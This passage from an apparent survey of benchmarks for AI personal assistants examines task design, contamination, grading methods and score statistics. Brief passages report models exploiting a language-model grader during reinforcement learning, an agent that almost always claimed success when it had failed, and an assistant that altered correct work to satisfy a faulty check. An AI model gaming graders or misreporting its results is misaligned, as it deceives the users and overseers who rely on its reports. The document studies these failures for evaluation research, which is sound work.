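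Froger and colleagues prevent many such disputes by making requests very precise. In one Gaia2 task, the user asks which city most of their friends live in, defines a friend as any contact they have had a one-to-one chat with, and asks for ties to be settled alphabetically. A real user would be unlikely to add these details. In the tasks about ambiguity, the user tells the assistant to report conflicts or unclear points, which makes the score fair but reveals part of what the assistant should notice for itself. Froger and colleagues acknowledge the tension between precision and realism. They also tried combining three or more abilities in one task but gave up because the results were unnatural.

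Jang and colleagues accept looser requests, such as asking whether Michael can afford both of his trips, and rely more on the judgement of the model that grades the answer. Natural wording therefore tends to make the check less certain.

Requests become especially odd when a language model writes them to fit a list of unrelated functions. Coca and colleagues found examples in three earlier datasets. In ToolBench, users mention APIs by name. In ToolAlpaca, a user asks the assistant to update a changed database connection but never gives the new one. One TaskBench request combines a job application, a new smartphone, notes on data structures, an audio recording and the installation of Zoom. Asper-Bench avoids the oddest requests because its functions all concern one company's calendar, staff and rooms, so it is easy to find reasons to use several at once.

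The author's own taste in requests is harder to correct. ASPERA's lead author ran the tasks and corrected GPT-4o's output, and two annotators with similar expertise later confirmed the quality. One request is for the ratio of Diarmuid's holidays to Anders's, and two of the paper's authors have those first names. The names are harmless, but people who work together in one office will think more easily of requests about managers and meeting rooms than of those a nurse or a parent of three would make. Reviewers from the same group can catch a faulty request, but they are unlikely to notice that a request is missing if none of them would have thought of it.

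### Tasks that models have already seen

Even a well-designed task is less useful for testing a model if it was in the model's training data, because the model may repeat a memorized answer instead of working it out. Researchers call this contamination. Publishing a benchmark lets others check and reuse it, but its tasks can then end up in the web pages and code that developers collect as training data.

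WorkBench is a clear example of this risk. The best model solved 43% of its tasks in 2024, and Claude Fable 5 solved 97.7% in 2026. Styles and Miller point out that all the tasks and answers have been public since 2024. They have no clean way to separate memorisation from progress and have not measured contamination, so they treat the rise as an upper limit on real improvement.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports two kinds of evidence that coding benchmarks have leaked into models' training data. First, models do much worse when somebody slightly changes the requirements or starting code of familiar tasks. Second, models working on a task sometimes state hidden test rules that appear neither in the instructions nor in anything they have seen while working, so they probably saw those rules in training. The paper also finds benchmark test sets in the training data of base models,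 which are models before developers train them to follow instructions.

Tests of personal assistants may have the same problem, although the evidence is more indirect. For WorkBench, an equivalent sign would be an assistant that deletes the right meeting without first searching for it. Developers of training data already treat overlap with these tests as a risk. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including the airline and retail tasks of the successor to tau-bench. The team looked for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with similar meaning, and compared the users' full scenarios, including facts that a user reveals only later in the conversation.

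This protects against overlap in the tasks that a team adds, but not against overlap with what the base model read earlier. AppWorld's hardest test set has 417 tasks with apps and functions that do not appear in its training tasks, so practice on the training tasks gives little direct help. Similarly, though, this separation no longer works if the test tasks themselves enter the training data.

The safest solution is to keep some tasks private, which Styles and Miller recommend for the next version of WorkBench. Templates take less work, because a program can fill them with new names and dates after every release. An assistant that remembers which meeting to delete would then fail, but one that remembers the steps would still have an advantage. The new version should therefore also change what the user wants, which brings back much of the work that templates save.

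## Checking what the program changed

After the assistant's program has run, a check program decides whether it did what the user wanted. Take the request to cancel the second meeting with Alice tomorrow if she declined, and suppose that the setup program has created this calendar for tomorrow:

| Time | Meeting | Guests | Alice's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 AM | Design review | Alice | Accepted |
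| 11:00 AM | Hiring update | Ben | Not invited |
| 2:00 PM | Project planning | Alice | Declined |
| 4:00 PM | Budget | Alice, Carla | Declined |

A correct program deletes the 2 PM meeting and changes nothing else. To test for this, the check program saves a copy of the calendar, runs the action program and compares the result with the copy. The comparison consists of assertions, which are statements that must all be true for the program to pass:

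1. The 2 PM meeting is gone.
2. The other three meetings still exist, with the same times and guests.
3. The calendar contains no new meetings.

A model might write any of these four programs:

- The correct program lists tomorrow's meetings with Alice, takes the second one and deletes it if she declined.
- The wrong-meeting program lists only the meetings that Alice declined and deletes the second of those, which is at 4 PM.
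- The overeager program deletes every meeting tomorrow that Alice declined.
- The unconditional program deletes the second meeting with Alice without looking at her reply.

The wrong-meeting program fails because the 2 PM meeting is still there and the 4 PM meeting is gone. The overeager program correctly deletes the 2 PM meeting but fails because it also deletes the 4 PM meeting. The unconditional program passes because, with this calendar, it does the same thing as the correct program.

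To catch it, the developers need another calendar, identical except that Alice has accepted the 2 PM meeting. The program should now do nothing, so the check only asserts that the calendar is unchanged.

| Program | Alice declined at 2 PM | Alice accepted at 2 PM | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Wrong-meeting | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Overeager | Fail | Fail | Fail |
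| Unconditional | Pass | Fail | Fail |

When Alice has accepted, the wrong-meeting program passes because she has declined only one meeting and the program finds no second one to delete. A blank program would also pass in that case, so the developers need to test with both calendars.

This calendar and these programs are illustrations, but ASPERA treats conditional requests the same way. Coca and colleagues count a task as solved only if the program runs without an error and passes every assertion for every set of starting data.

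Even two calendars can miss a mistake. A program that cancels the meeting unless Alice has accepted would pass with both, and only a calendar in which she hasn't replied would expose it. Coca and colleagues acknowledge that they vary the starting data very little. They assume that users know their own calendars, so they vary the data only for requests that depend on other people's calendars or on room bookings. They also always create the people and meetings that a request mentions, so their checks, unlike some WorkBench tasks, don't cover a request to cancel a meeting that doesn't exist.

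The check in this example can be simple because only one final calendar is right. Many requests have several acceptable outcomes, and benchmarks deal with them in different ways.

| Method | Used in | What the check compares | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | WorkBench, tau-bench | The final databases with the one correct version | Code |
| Assertions | AppWorld, ASPERA | Relevant data before and after the run | Code |
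| Required and forbidden events | ToolSandbox | The steps of the run with two lists of events | Code |
| Matching each change | Gaia2 | Every change with a reference list, including order and timing | Code, with a language model for free text |
| Rubric | MyPCBench | The actions and screenshots with a list of criteria | A language model |

### Comparing the whole database

WorkBench has the strictest rule, requiring all five of its databases to be identical to the correct version after the run. The assistant can take any steps to reach that result. In one example, it tries to create a task on a board called "Front End", gets an error because the board's name is "Front end", and tries again with the right name. Styles and colleagues point out that a test that compares function calls could fail the assistant for the extra call, while WorkBench passes it.

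The rule also catches harm that nobody predicted. If an assistant books the right meeting but deletes a customer record, the databases don't match and the assistant fails. Styles and colleagues separately count the tasks in which the assistant changed the data wrongly. They call any such change a side effect, even a mistake in the requested change itself.

With all 26 functions available, GPT-4 failed 57% of the tasks. Across all the kinds of task, it made a wrong change in about 24% of tasks and failed another 33% without changing any data. It failed 35% of calendar tasks and made a wrong change in 22% of them. When managing customer records, it failed 77% of tasks but made a wrong change in only 6%. A user would probably prefer an assistant that does nothing to one that deletes the wrong meeting, but both failures lower the success rate equally.

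The disadvantage is that the request must determine every detail saved in the databases. For example, one WorkBench request gives a meeting's title and length, asks for the earliest free time tomorrow, and supplies the exact text of an email to send if no meeting is necessary. The request for a team lunch would not work here because it doesn't specify the event's name.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, apply the same rule to customer service and add a test of what the assistant tells the customer. The score for a run is

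r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and r_output is 1 if the assistant's replies contain all the required text. Otherwise each is 0. The assistant has to pass both tests, because a zero in either makes the score zero.

In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can do only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The assistant passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its replies include "54.04" and "41.64".

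The simulated customer words things differently in each run, which could lead to different outcomes. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote the customer's instructions until only one outcome was possible. They ran GPT-4 Turbo more than 40 times on each retail task and inspected the tasks it rarely or never solved.

Searching for exact text is fast but crude. An assistant passes even if it confuses Mei's two amounts or quotes $1,041.64, which contains "41.64", but fails if it rounds the first amount to $54.

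### Assertions that allow several right outcomes

Assertions let the developers decide which details matter. In AppWorld, the assertions compare the databases before and after the run to check that every expected change happened and no unexpected one did. They don't require the assistant to make the changes in a particular way. In the AppWorld-UL task about forwarding an email to an address that doesn't exist, Chen and colleagues check that the email has the right content and went to the address the user supplies when asked.

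When GPT-4o drafted the check programs for Asper-Bench, Coca and colleagues gave it rules about what to ignore:

- The check must never compare the names of meetings, so "Lunch" and "Team lunch" both pass.
- It should sort the guests alphabetically, so that their order doesn't matter.
- If the user wants information, it should accept the answer in several forms, for example as a list of names or a list of employee records.

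Different rules for repeating an event can produce the same reminders. If the user wants a reminder on Wednesdays, for example, the program can state the weekday in the rule, or leave it out if the first reminder already falls on a Wednesday. Coca and colleagues therefore provide a function that lists the resulting events, and the check compares those instead of the rules.

Assertions can also be too strict. One of the rules for GPT-4o says that if the user gives no length for a meeting, the check should confirm that it lasts 16 minutes, the library's default when the program sets no end time. A program that sensibly books an hour for the team lunch would then fail, unless whoever wrote the check made an exception.

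They can also be too lenient, because a check program in ASPERA saves only the data its writer considers relevant. If the check for Alice's meeting saves only the calendar, a program that also cancels somebody's room booking will pass. WorkBench would catch this because it compares everything.

A check also needs to cover what the program should have removed. One user wanted to move the meetings that overlapped with the annual review to the same time the next day. OpenAI's o1-mini added copies of the meetings to the next day's calendar but left the originals in place. An assertion that covered only the next day's calendar would have missed the error.

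In AppWorld-UL, the assistant can sometimes reach the right outcome by guessing. When Chen and colleagues made the simulated user refuse to reveal anything, GPT-5.5 still completed 12.8% of the tasks. Their main score therefore also checks whether the assistant asked all the necessary questions. The assistant can ask other questions without failing, because some of them may be reasonable.

### Required and forbidden events

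ToolSandbox checks the steps of a run as well as the result. Lu and colleagues call the events that must happen milestones and those that must not happen minefields. When the user wants to text a friend but cellular service is off, there are four required events:

1. The phone's settings show that cellular service is on.
2. The assistant searches the contacts with the correct arguments, before or after turning on cellular service.
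3. The assistant calls `send_message` with the correct arguments, after both of these.
4. The message database contains a message to exactly the right number, with roughly the expected text.

The check gives each step of the run a similarity between 0 and 1 with each required event. It then looks for the way of pairing steps with events that has the highest average similarity and respects the order. The final score is

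score = S₊ × I(S₋ = 0)

S₊ is the average similarity for the required events, and S₋ is the similarity for the forbidden ones. I equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. If three of the four required events match perfectly and the fourth, a message, has a similarity of 0.5, the score is 0.875. If a forbidden event occurs, the score is 0.

Lu and colleagues use forbidden events mainly for tasks they deliberately made impossible. In one, the assistant must work out how far away a date is, but has no function to get the current time. Calling `timestamp_diff`, which calculates the difference between two times, is forbidden because the assistant would have to invent one of the times. GPT-4 invented the current time and called the function, so it scored 0.

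Partial credit shows how far an assistant got, which helps researchers find its weaknesses. But an assistant that turns on cellular service and finds the right contact but never sends the message completes two of the four events, which doesn't help the user. The required events can also exclude reasonable alternatives. An assistant that finds the friend's number in an old message would lose credit for not searching the contacts, even if the text arrives.

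The forbidden list has the opposite weakness, because it catches only the events someone thought of in advance. If the assistant texts the right friend and then a stranger, the formula sets the score to zero only if the list covers the second message.

### Matching every change to a reference

Gaia2's check compares each change the assistant makes with the annotators' list of correct actions. Sending the user a message counts as a change, so the check covers answers too. It ignores actions that only read data, because an assistant can search in many ways and still do the right thing. Froger and colleagues describe several tests that the assistant must pass:

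- **Number.** The assistant must have used the same functions as the reference, the same number of times. If the reference has one email and two calendar events, a third event is a failure.
- **Content.** Each reference action needs a matching action by the assistant. Code compares details that must be exact, such as which email the assistant replied to. A language model compares free text, such as the body of the reply.
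- **Order.** An action must come after any actions it depends on. If the assistant has to look up a replacement guest by emailing a colleague, it can't invite the guest first. Independent actions can happen in any order.
- **Timing.** Where a scenario sets a delay, the action must fall within a window around the right moment. In the cab scenario, the assistant has to order the cab about three minutes after its messages go unanswered.

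In conversations with several requests, the check runs after each one and ends the scenario if the assistant has failed.

This method catches mistakes that an exact match of the final databases misses. Suppose an assistant adds an event in the wrong place, notices, and corrects it. The final calendar is right, so WorkBench's rule would pass the assistant, but Gaia2's check can distinguish this run from one that was correct from the start. *ARE* presents this as useful for safety. The mistake would matter if the guests had already received the wrong invitation, but if only the user can see the event, most people would be happy with the correction.

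The drawback is that only one set of changes counts as correct. If the reference sends a message in the Messages app and the assistant uses the Chats app, the assistant fails, even if the friend reads both. The annotators avoid this by stating the user's preferences explicitly, which is one reason Gaia2's requests are so precise.

Using a language model to check free text also gives models something to exploit during training. Researchers at Meta used the check for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and some models learned to exploit it. The team then added a test in which a language model judges whether the assistant's messages make sense overall. A check that works well for measuring a model may therefore fail once a model trains against it.

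### Letting a language model grade the run

Some requests are too open-ended for any of these methods. When Michael Scott asks whether he can afford both of his trips, a correct answer can take many forms. MyPCBench therefore has a rubric for each task, with 3 to 13 criteria written in ordinary language and 1,191 criteria across all tasks.

A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judges one criterion at a time. It receives the request, the criterion, the full list of the assistant's actions and every screenshot, and returns success or failure. Jang and colleagues report two measures. The rubric score gives credit for each criterion passed, according to its weight, while the perfect rate is the share of tasks that pass every criterion. The open model Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, for example, had a rubric score of 42.5% but a perfect rate of only 7.6%.

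The perfect rate is closer to what a user cares about, but more sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge were wrong about 2% of criteria at random, it would make at least one mistake in about 12% of tasks, given an average of 6.5 criteria per task. Jang and colleagues took the method from an earlier benchmark of web tasks, where they had compared its judgements with those of people. That comparison is reassuring about the method, but it doesn't measure how often the judge is wrong about Michael's computer.

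Rubrics can describe almost any outcome, and a criterion can forbid an action. But the judge scores only what the criteria mention, so an unwanted bank transfer may not lower the score if no criterion covers it. Partial credit makes this worse, because an assistant that pays the wrong person can still earn points for the rest of the task. The rubric score has no equivalent of ToolSandbox's rule that a forbidden event reduces the score to zero.

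### Harm that the final data doesn't show

Some mistakes leave the databases in the right state. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this about tau-bench, describing a score of 1 as perhaps necessary but not sufficient for success. For example, the shop's rules require the customer's explicit confirmation before a return, but an assistant that skips this step produces the same database as one that asks. A scoring rule that misses such violations overstates how well assistants follow the rules, by an amount that can't be determined from the score.

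Checks on calendars can also miss mistakes. Suppose an assistant deletes a meeting by mistake and then recreates it with the same details. A check that compares only times and guests will find nothing wrong. In a real office, the guests would have received a cancellation and then a new invitation, and some might have made other plans in between.

A check that looks only at changes will miss harm done by reading. For example, it will pass an assistant that opens the user's medical emails while looking for a restaurant booking. Checking only changes is reasonable for measuring whether the assistant completes the task, since developers can't list every acceptable search. Measuring privacy would require separate rules about what the assistant may open and reveal. Tau-bench tests whether the replies contain the necessary text, but an assistant can add somebody else's address and still pass.

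Developers could write more assertions about the steps of a run, as Chen and colleagues do for questions to the user. However, each one risks ruling out an acceptable method. Such assertions make more sense where the step itself matters to someone, such as getting permission before spending money, than where it is only how the developers expected the task to be done.

### Testing the checks themselves

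A check program can be wrong, like any other software. Styles and Miller did not correct WorkBench until two years after its release, but developers have several ways to find such faults earlier.

For ToolSandbox, one expert wrote each scenario and another played the assistant to test the required and forbidden events. *ARE* altered the annotators' correct actions, sometimes in ways that shouldn't matter and sometimes in ways that should make the run fail, and confirmed that the check could tell the two kinds of change apart. These alterations reveal only the kinds of mistake that the developers expect.

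The *ARE* team therefore also tested the check on 450 real runs by several models on Gaia2 scenarios. People labelled each run with the verdict the check should give. For comparison, the team gave a language model all the actions and criteria in a single prompt and had it decide on its own. Both methods used Llama 3.3 70B.

| Measure | Gaia2's check | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the human labels | 0.98 | 0.72 |
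| Precision: share of accepted runs that were really successes | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Recall: share of real successes that it accepted | 0.95 | 0.83 |

These figures imply that roughly a third of the runs succeeded and that the language model alone accepted about a hundred failed runs, while Gaia2's check accepted one or two. Both checks used the same model, so the improvement comes from having code compare everything it can and leaving only the free text to the model.

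The labels record the verdict that the check should give under its own rules, so high agreement won't reveal whether those rules are too strict. For instance, they might reject a message sent through another app. High agreement also doesn't show whether real users would agree with the verdicts. Llama 3.3 is an old model, so the comparison is weak evidence about what a better judge could do.

More recent work evaluates check programs written by language models. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 tasks in simulated copies of four web services, including Slack and a calendar. In the main experiment, two DeepSeek models wrote check programs for 48 of the tasks. The researchers then changed the starting data, but not the request or the check program, and tested whether the program still gave the right verdicts.

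In one task, the user wants to assign a garden plot to Rashida and "keep its initial status". In the original data, the plot's status is Active, and one of the check programs required it to be Active at the end. When the team changed the starting status to Dormant, the program rejected the correct result and accepted one in which the assistant had wrongly changed the status to Active. Like the program that always cancels Alice's meeting, this check works for one set of data because its fixed value happens to be correct there.

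Such mistakes were fairly rare. Each model wrote 96 programs, two per task. Of DeepSeek Flash's programs, 89 judged every result correctly with the original data, and 83 of those still did after the change. For DeepSeek Pro, the figures were 83 and 80. Changing data unrelated to the request did not affect the verdicts.

Other mistakes appeared only when the team replayed an old solution with the new data. One check program had judged all twelve results in the main test correctly, but in the replay it accepted a result that left out one of nine required files. It had looked for the relevant information in the wrong part of that file.

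Ning and colleagues also compared check programs with a language model that inspected the data through the apps' functions. For this comparison, both used DeepSeek Flash. On 99 failed results and 36 correct ones from tasks that involved sets of items, they made opposite mistakes:

| | Check programs | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong result | 3.5% | 31.7% |
| Accepted a correct result | 77.8% | 98.6% |

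The programs rejected more than a fifth of the correct results, so a benchmark that relied on them would underestimate a good assistant, while one that relied on the judge would overestimate a careless one. The team had created many of the wrong results by adding a specific fault to a correct one. On a broader set of 556 results from assistants' actual attempts, the judge did better, with a balanced accuracy of 99.0% compared with 92.1% for the programs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on correct results and the accuracy on wrong ones. The programs were faster, with a median of 0.6 seconds per result compared with about 21 seconds for the judge.

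According to Ning and colleagues, *VerifierBench*, another 2026 test of generated check programs, also found them better at rejecting wrong results than at accepting valid alternatives. Models wrote the programs in these tests without human correction, so those programs probably have more faults than the checks in AppWorld, where people wrote the assertions, or in Asper-Bench, where a developer corrected GPT-4o's drafts. Still, the findings suggest that reviewers should look for valid results that a check rejects as well as wrong ones that it accepts.

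All of these figures depend on the team's own reference verdicts, so the team had GPT-6 Astra review 195 results without seeing those verdicts. It agreed in 191 of the 192 cases it could decide. In the other case, the assistant had created an extra label that nothing used. The reference required a single label, but GPT-6 Astra considered the task complete. Whether a harmless leftover counts as a side effect depends on what the user would mind, so better checking code can't settle it. The reviewer was also a language model, so it may miss the same errors as the people and models whose work it reviewed.

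A faulty check does more damage when the assistant acts on its result. Ning and colleagues used check programs to decide whether an assistant could deliver its work or had to continue. In one run, the assistant had correctly assigned some issues to the current Backend team, but the program still had the old team stored and rejected the work. The assistant then moved two issues to the old team, and the program accepted them.

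The researchers tested 44 such pairings of a check program with an assistant's run, each from two starting points. In 33 pairings, the program made no errors on results with the changed data, and 32 of these led to a correct delivery from both starting points. Only one of the other 11 did. When assistants stopped partway through a task, a plain instruction to finish the request and preserve completed work led to 42 correct deliveries out of 44, compared with 33 for the check programs.

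## Running the model and reading its scores

Once a task works, researchers still have to decide how the model may act on it. In one Gaia2 task, the user wants every contact aged 24 or younger to become a year older. A benchmark can let the model do this in three ways:

- The model writes one complete program, which runs once, and never sees the result. Asper-Bench works this way.
- The model writes code in steps. It might print a few contacts to see how the app stores ages, then write a loop that changes them, then print the changed contacts to check them. The code agents in AppWorld and AppWorld-UL work this way.
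- The model makes function calls. It fetches the contacts, reads them and changes each one with a separate call.

Coca and colleagues allow only one attempt because each further attempt keeps the user waiting and a trial run can do harm. If a program books the team lunch and then crashes while reserving a room, running a corrected version from the start will book a second lunch. They acknowledge that people write code by running pieces of it and fixing what goes wrong, and that a model without this option has to write code in advance for everything its program might find in the calendar.

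A code agent can look at the data first, but it doesn't have to. If its first attempt leaves an extra lunch behind, the agent must notice and delete it to pass AppWorld's check. Function calls are the easiest to supervise because the software around the model can stop a single payment and ask the user for permission, whereas a program may make that payment in a loop with twenty others.

### Why code helps

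A program for the contacts request can be very short. The function names here are made up:

```python
for contact in get_contacts():
    if contact.age <= 24:
        update_contact(contact.id, age=contact.age + 1)
```

Suppose 30 of the user's 200 contacts are young enough. An agent that makes one function call per step needs 31 steps, while a code agent can do all the work in one step.

Writing code also reduces how much data the model has to read and copy. A function-calling agent receives all 200 contacts as text, which takes up space in its context (the text that a model can read at one time) for the rest of the task. It must then write 30 identifiers and 30 new ages without error. A program keeps the contacts in a variable, copies the identifiers and calculates the ages, so the model reads only what the program prints.

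Code has a similar effect in robotics. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), where GPT-6 Astra controls robots, each piece of code carried out an average of 2.1 robot actions, compared with 0.65 per function-calling step.

Writing code probably helps for reasons beyond combining several actions in one step. When Froger and colleagues let models make several function calls at once on Gaia2, the models saved time and tokens but did not solve more scenarios. Each line of a program can use the results of earlier lines, which isn't possible with calls made at the same time.

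The best evidence on personal assistants is still the comparison on AppWorld-UL, where Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 21 points higher with code than with function calls, and GPT-5.5 about 18 points higher. The advantage is smaller for some other models. The table covers the 306 tasks that need only one kind of exchange with the user, and its figures are averages of the results that Chen and colleagues report for each kind.

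| Model | Code | Function calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 29% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 52% | 32% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 40% | 29% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 36% | 30% |

The five models score almost the same with function calls, but their scores with code range from 36% to 58%. Kimi and DeepSeek gain little from using code, and their function-call scores are not unusually high. One possible explanation is that even strong models fail at long chains of single calls, while code lets models that program better score higher. Developers may also have trained some models more heavily on writing code, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

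Code helps less when the difficulty lies in finding the right information. *Era by Eon* (2026) tested agents on questions about a company's records. On 27 questions whose answers the agent could calculate, GPT-6 Astra got 24 right with code and 8 without. On eight other questions, which test whether an agent can find hidden knowledge, it got 12 of 24 runs right with code and 13 without. Claude Fable 5.1 got 15 right with code and 18 without. The versions with and without code ran in different agent programs (the software that passes messages between a model and its tools), so code may not be the only reason for the differences.

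### ASPERA's results from 2024

Coca and colleagues tested models from 2024, so their scores are now history. They are still useful for showing how much the setup matters.

| Setup | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full documentation, five example programs | 80.1% | 45.3% |
| Full documentation, one example program | 72.8% | 36.5% |
| Model selects the functions, one example program | 28.4% | 11.5% |

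The other models ranged from 2.4% for CodeGemma, a small open model, to 51.4% for o1-mini.

The middle row makes the comparison fair. Coca and colleagues showed the model only one example when it had to select functions, because five would have revealed functions it had failed to select. Cutting the examples from five to one lowered o1's score by about 7 points, and having to select the functions lowered it by another 44.

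When o1 had to select functions, it often overlooked their dependencies. For example, a program that uses `find_events` also needs the class `Event`, which describes what the function returns. The reference solutions use `find_events` 67 times, and in 29 of those cases o1 left out at least one of the two. It also selected `add_event` in only 41% of the cases that needed it. When given the documentation, o1 solved 66% of the tasks that use `add_event`, so its difficulty was mostly in recognising that it would need the function.

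Coca and colleagues also compared the models on groups of ten requests. Both solved all the simple ones, such as putting an event on a given date. On requests with complicated time expressions, o1 solved 63% and GPT-4o 20%. On scheduling under constraints, o1 solved 87% and GPT-4o 47%. With ten requests in each group, only the largest gaps are good evidence of a difference between the models.

### Crashes, wrong outcomes and needless questions

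Coca and colleagues sort the failures into three types. A user's request for a team Christmas party ten days before Christmas, from the morning until 10 PM, can illustrate two of them.

- In an execution error, the program crashes. One model passed a plain date to a function that accepts only a date combined with a time.
- In a handback error, the program needlessly returns the task to the user. Another attempt at the party stopped and asked for a different date. The model had applied a rule against weekend meetings, although the rule does not apply when the user has chosen the date.
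- In a task completion error, the program runs normally but does the wrong thing. Asked whether Ari or James is on holiday for longer next month, one model added up all their holidays, whatever the month.

Crashes make up a larger share of weaker models' errors, while stronger models' errors are more often wrong outcomes or needless returns of control to the user. Most crashes come from misusing the library, for example by inventing a property that an object doesn't have. As models improve at this, the remaining failures are mostly misunderstandings of the request. Stronger models also write longer programs with more branches. GPT-3.5 Turbo's programs were about 12 lines shorter than the reference solutions, while o1's were about 9 lines longer. Some of the extra branches stop the program to ask the user for input, and each use of this option risks stopping without good reason. GPT-3.5 Turbo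 used it 52 times, GPT-4o 170 times and o1 291 times.

These are shares of each model's failures. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed 89% of the tasks and o1 about 20%, so o1's larger share of wrong outcomes doesn't mean that it did more damage.

A second attempt would have fixed only some of the crashed programs. Coca and colleagues corrected a sample of crashes by hand and found that the rest of the code was right in about half of GPT-4o's programs and a quarter of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. An agent that works in steps sees the error message and can fix the crash, but it gets no message when its program adds up the wrong holidays.

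*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) reports the same problem in a simulated company. The paper's code agent ran on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 and worked in Odoo, a program for managing sales, stock and staff. With Claude, it scored above 80% on ten easy scenarios. On harder ones it made mistakes that raised no error. When told to order only from American suppliers, it wrote code that searched the suppliers' names for words such as "American" and "Northern", although the database recorded each supplier's country. The agent almost always reported success, even when it had failed. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that training on code teaches models to assume a task is done once the program runs.

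Coca and colleagues argue that users can often recover from a crash, while the other two types of error are often irreversible. This is convincing for a wrongly deleted meeting, but less so for a needless question, which the user can resolve with one reply if the program stopped before it changed anything. A crash can be hard to recover from if the program had already sent half of the invitations.

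### How far a score can be off

The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of the requests its developers could have written, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of a success rate p on n tasks is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The range within about two standard errors of the score contains the true rate about 95% of the time. For o1's 80.1% on 250 tasks, the standard error is 2.5 points, so the range is 75% to 85%. For GPT-4o's 45.3%, the range is 39% to 52%, which includes o1-mini's score of 51.4%. Coca and colleagues ran the commercial models three times and averaged the results. This reduces the effect of randomness in the models' answers, but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, because all three runs use the same 250.

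Researchers can compare two models more precisely if both attempt the same tasks. Suppose one model solves 18 more of the 250 tasks than another, a gap of about 7 percentage points. If the first model alone solved 25 tasks and the second alone solved 7, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. If those numbers were 60 and 42, chance would remain a real possibility. The two success rates would be the same in both cases, so readers need the results for each task to tell them apart.

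*Argo-Bench* (2026) tests agents on companies' data work, and its solved rate has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. In a task-by-task comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 leads the next three models, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, by 7.7 to 10.0 points. Those three are too close together to rank.

The formula also assumes that tasks are independent, which is wrong when one template produces several of them. *Argo-Bench* therefore calculates its margins from its 146 underlying scenarios, not from the larger number of tasks. The same problem affects GPT-5.5's score of 85.3% on the original versions of the AppWorld tasks that Chen and colleagues altered, because the 102 tasks came from only 34 templates. The margin is about 7 points if all the tasks are independent, and about 12 if the three tasks from each template always succeed or fail together. The right figure is somewhere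 in between.

Published margins can be too narrow for a similar reason. Froger and colleagues report GPT-5's score on ambiguous requests as 51.9 ± 2.3. The 2.3 is one standard error, and it matches the formula for 480 independent attempts, but the 480 were three attempts at each of 160 scenarios. If the three attempts usually end the same way, the standard error is closer to 4 points and the 95% range is nearly 8 points either way.

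### Passing once and passing every time

Someone who relies on an assistant every week needs it to succeed every time. AppWorld's scenario score comes close to measuring that consistency, because it counts a scenario only if the assistant completes all three tasks in it. GPT-5.5 passed 85.3% of the tasks but completed 70.6% of the scenarios.

The model would have completed about 62% (0.853³) of the scenarios if failures were independent, and 85.3% if the three tasks in each scenario always succeeded or failed together. The actual figure lies between the two, so the failures cluster loosely. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because 15 failures placed at random among the 102 tasks would land in ten or fewer of the 34 scenarios only about 1.4% of the time.

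Weaker models showed much stronger clustering. On *AppWorld Challenge*, a leaderboard at Princeton University for AppWorld's hardest test set, the best entry used GPT-4o and solved 30.2% of the tasks and 13.0% of the scenarios. If its failures had been independent, it would have solved under 3% of the scenarios.

The three tasks in a scenario differ in their details, so this score can't show whether the assistant would succeed again on exactly the same task. For tau-bench, Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an assistant succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. They run each task n times and count the successes, c. The task's score is

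C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The score is therefore the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded, and pass^k is the average over all tasks. If an assistant succeeds in six of eight attempts at a task, its score there is 0.75 for k = 1, 0.54 for k = 2 and 0.21 for k = 4.

Two assistants with the same average can differ greatly on this measure. Suppose one always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, while another has a 60% chance on every task. Both score 60% on a single attempt. If a task counts only when all three attempts succeed, the first still scores 60% but the second scores 22%. The first is much more useful because its owner can learn which requests to trust it with.

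Recent models are closer to passing the same tasks every time than to having an equal chance on every task. CAR-bench tests in-car assistants, and its *Dev Set Leaderboard* gives scores for one attempt and for three. GPT-5.2 leads on one attempt, with 68% against 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. When all three attempts must succeed, Claude leads by 58% to 53%. If each model had been equally likely to pass every task, both scores would have fallen to about 30%.

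Models with similar average scores can differ more in how consistently they succeed. In *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that write code for business software, Claude Opus 4.6 beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.3 points on average, and by 11.9 points when all five attempts had to succeed.

Some developers do the opposite and count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. This makes an assistant look better, but users benefit only if they can tell which attempt was right. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) reports both kinds of score for a company's assistant on 165 research questions from the GAIA benchmark. The assistant got 75.2% right under a rule that takes one attempt per question, with a 95% range of 68% to 81%. Taking the best of all its runs raised the score to 83.0%. The 77.6% in an earlier company report came from mixing the two rules.

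The same problem affects comparisons on Gaia2. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated four parts of the benchmark into ten languages. Their main score is the best of three attempts, which they chose to allow a direct comparison with the original, but Froger and colleagues' main table gives the success rate of a single attempt. A higher figure in the newer paper is therefore not by itself evidence of progress.

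### Results by capability and by number of apps

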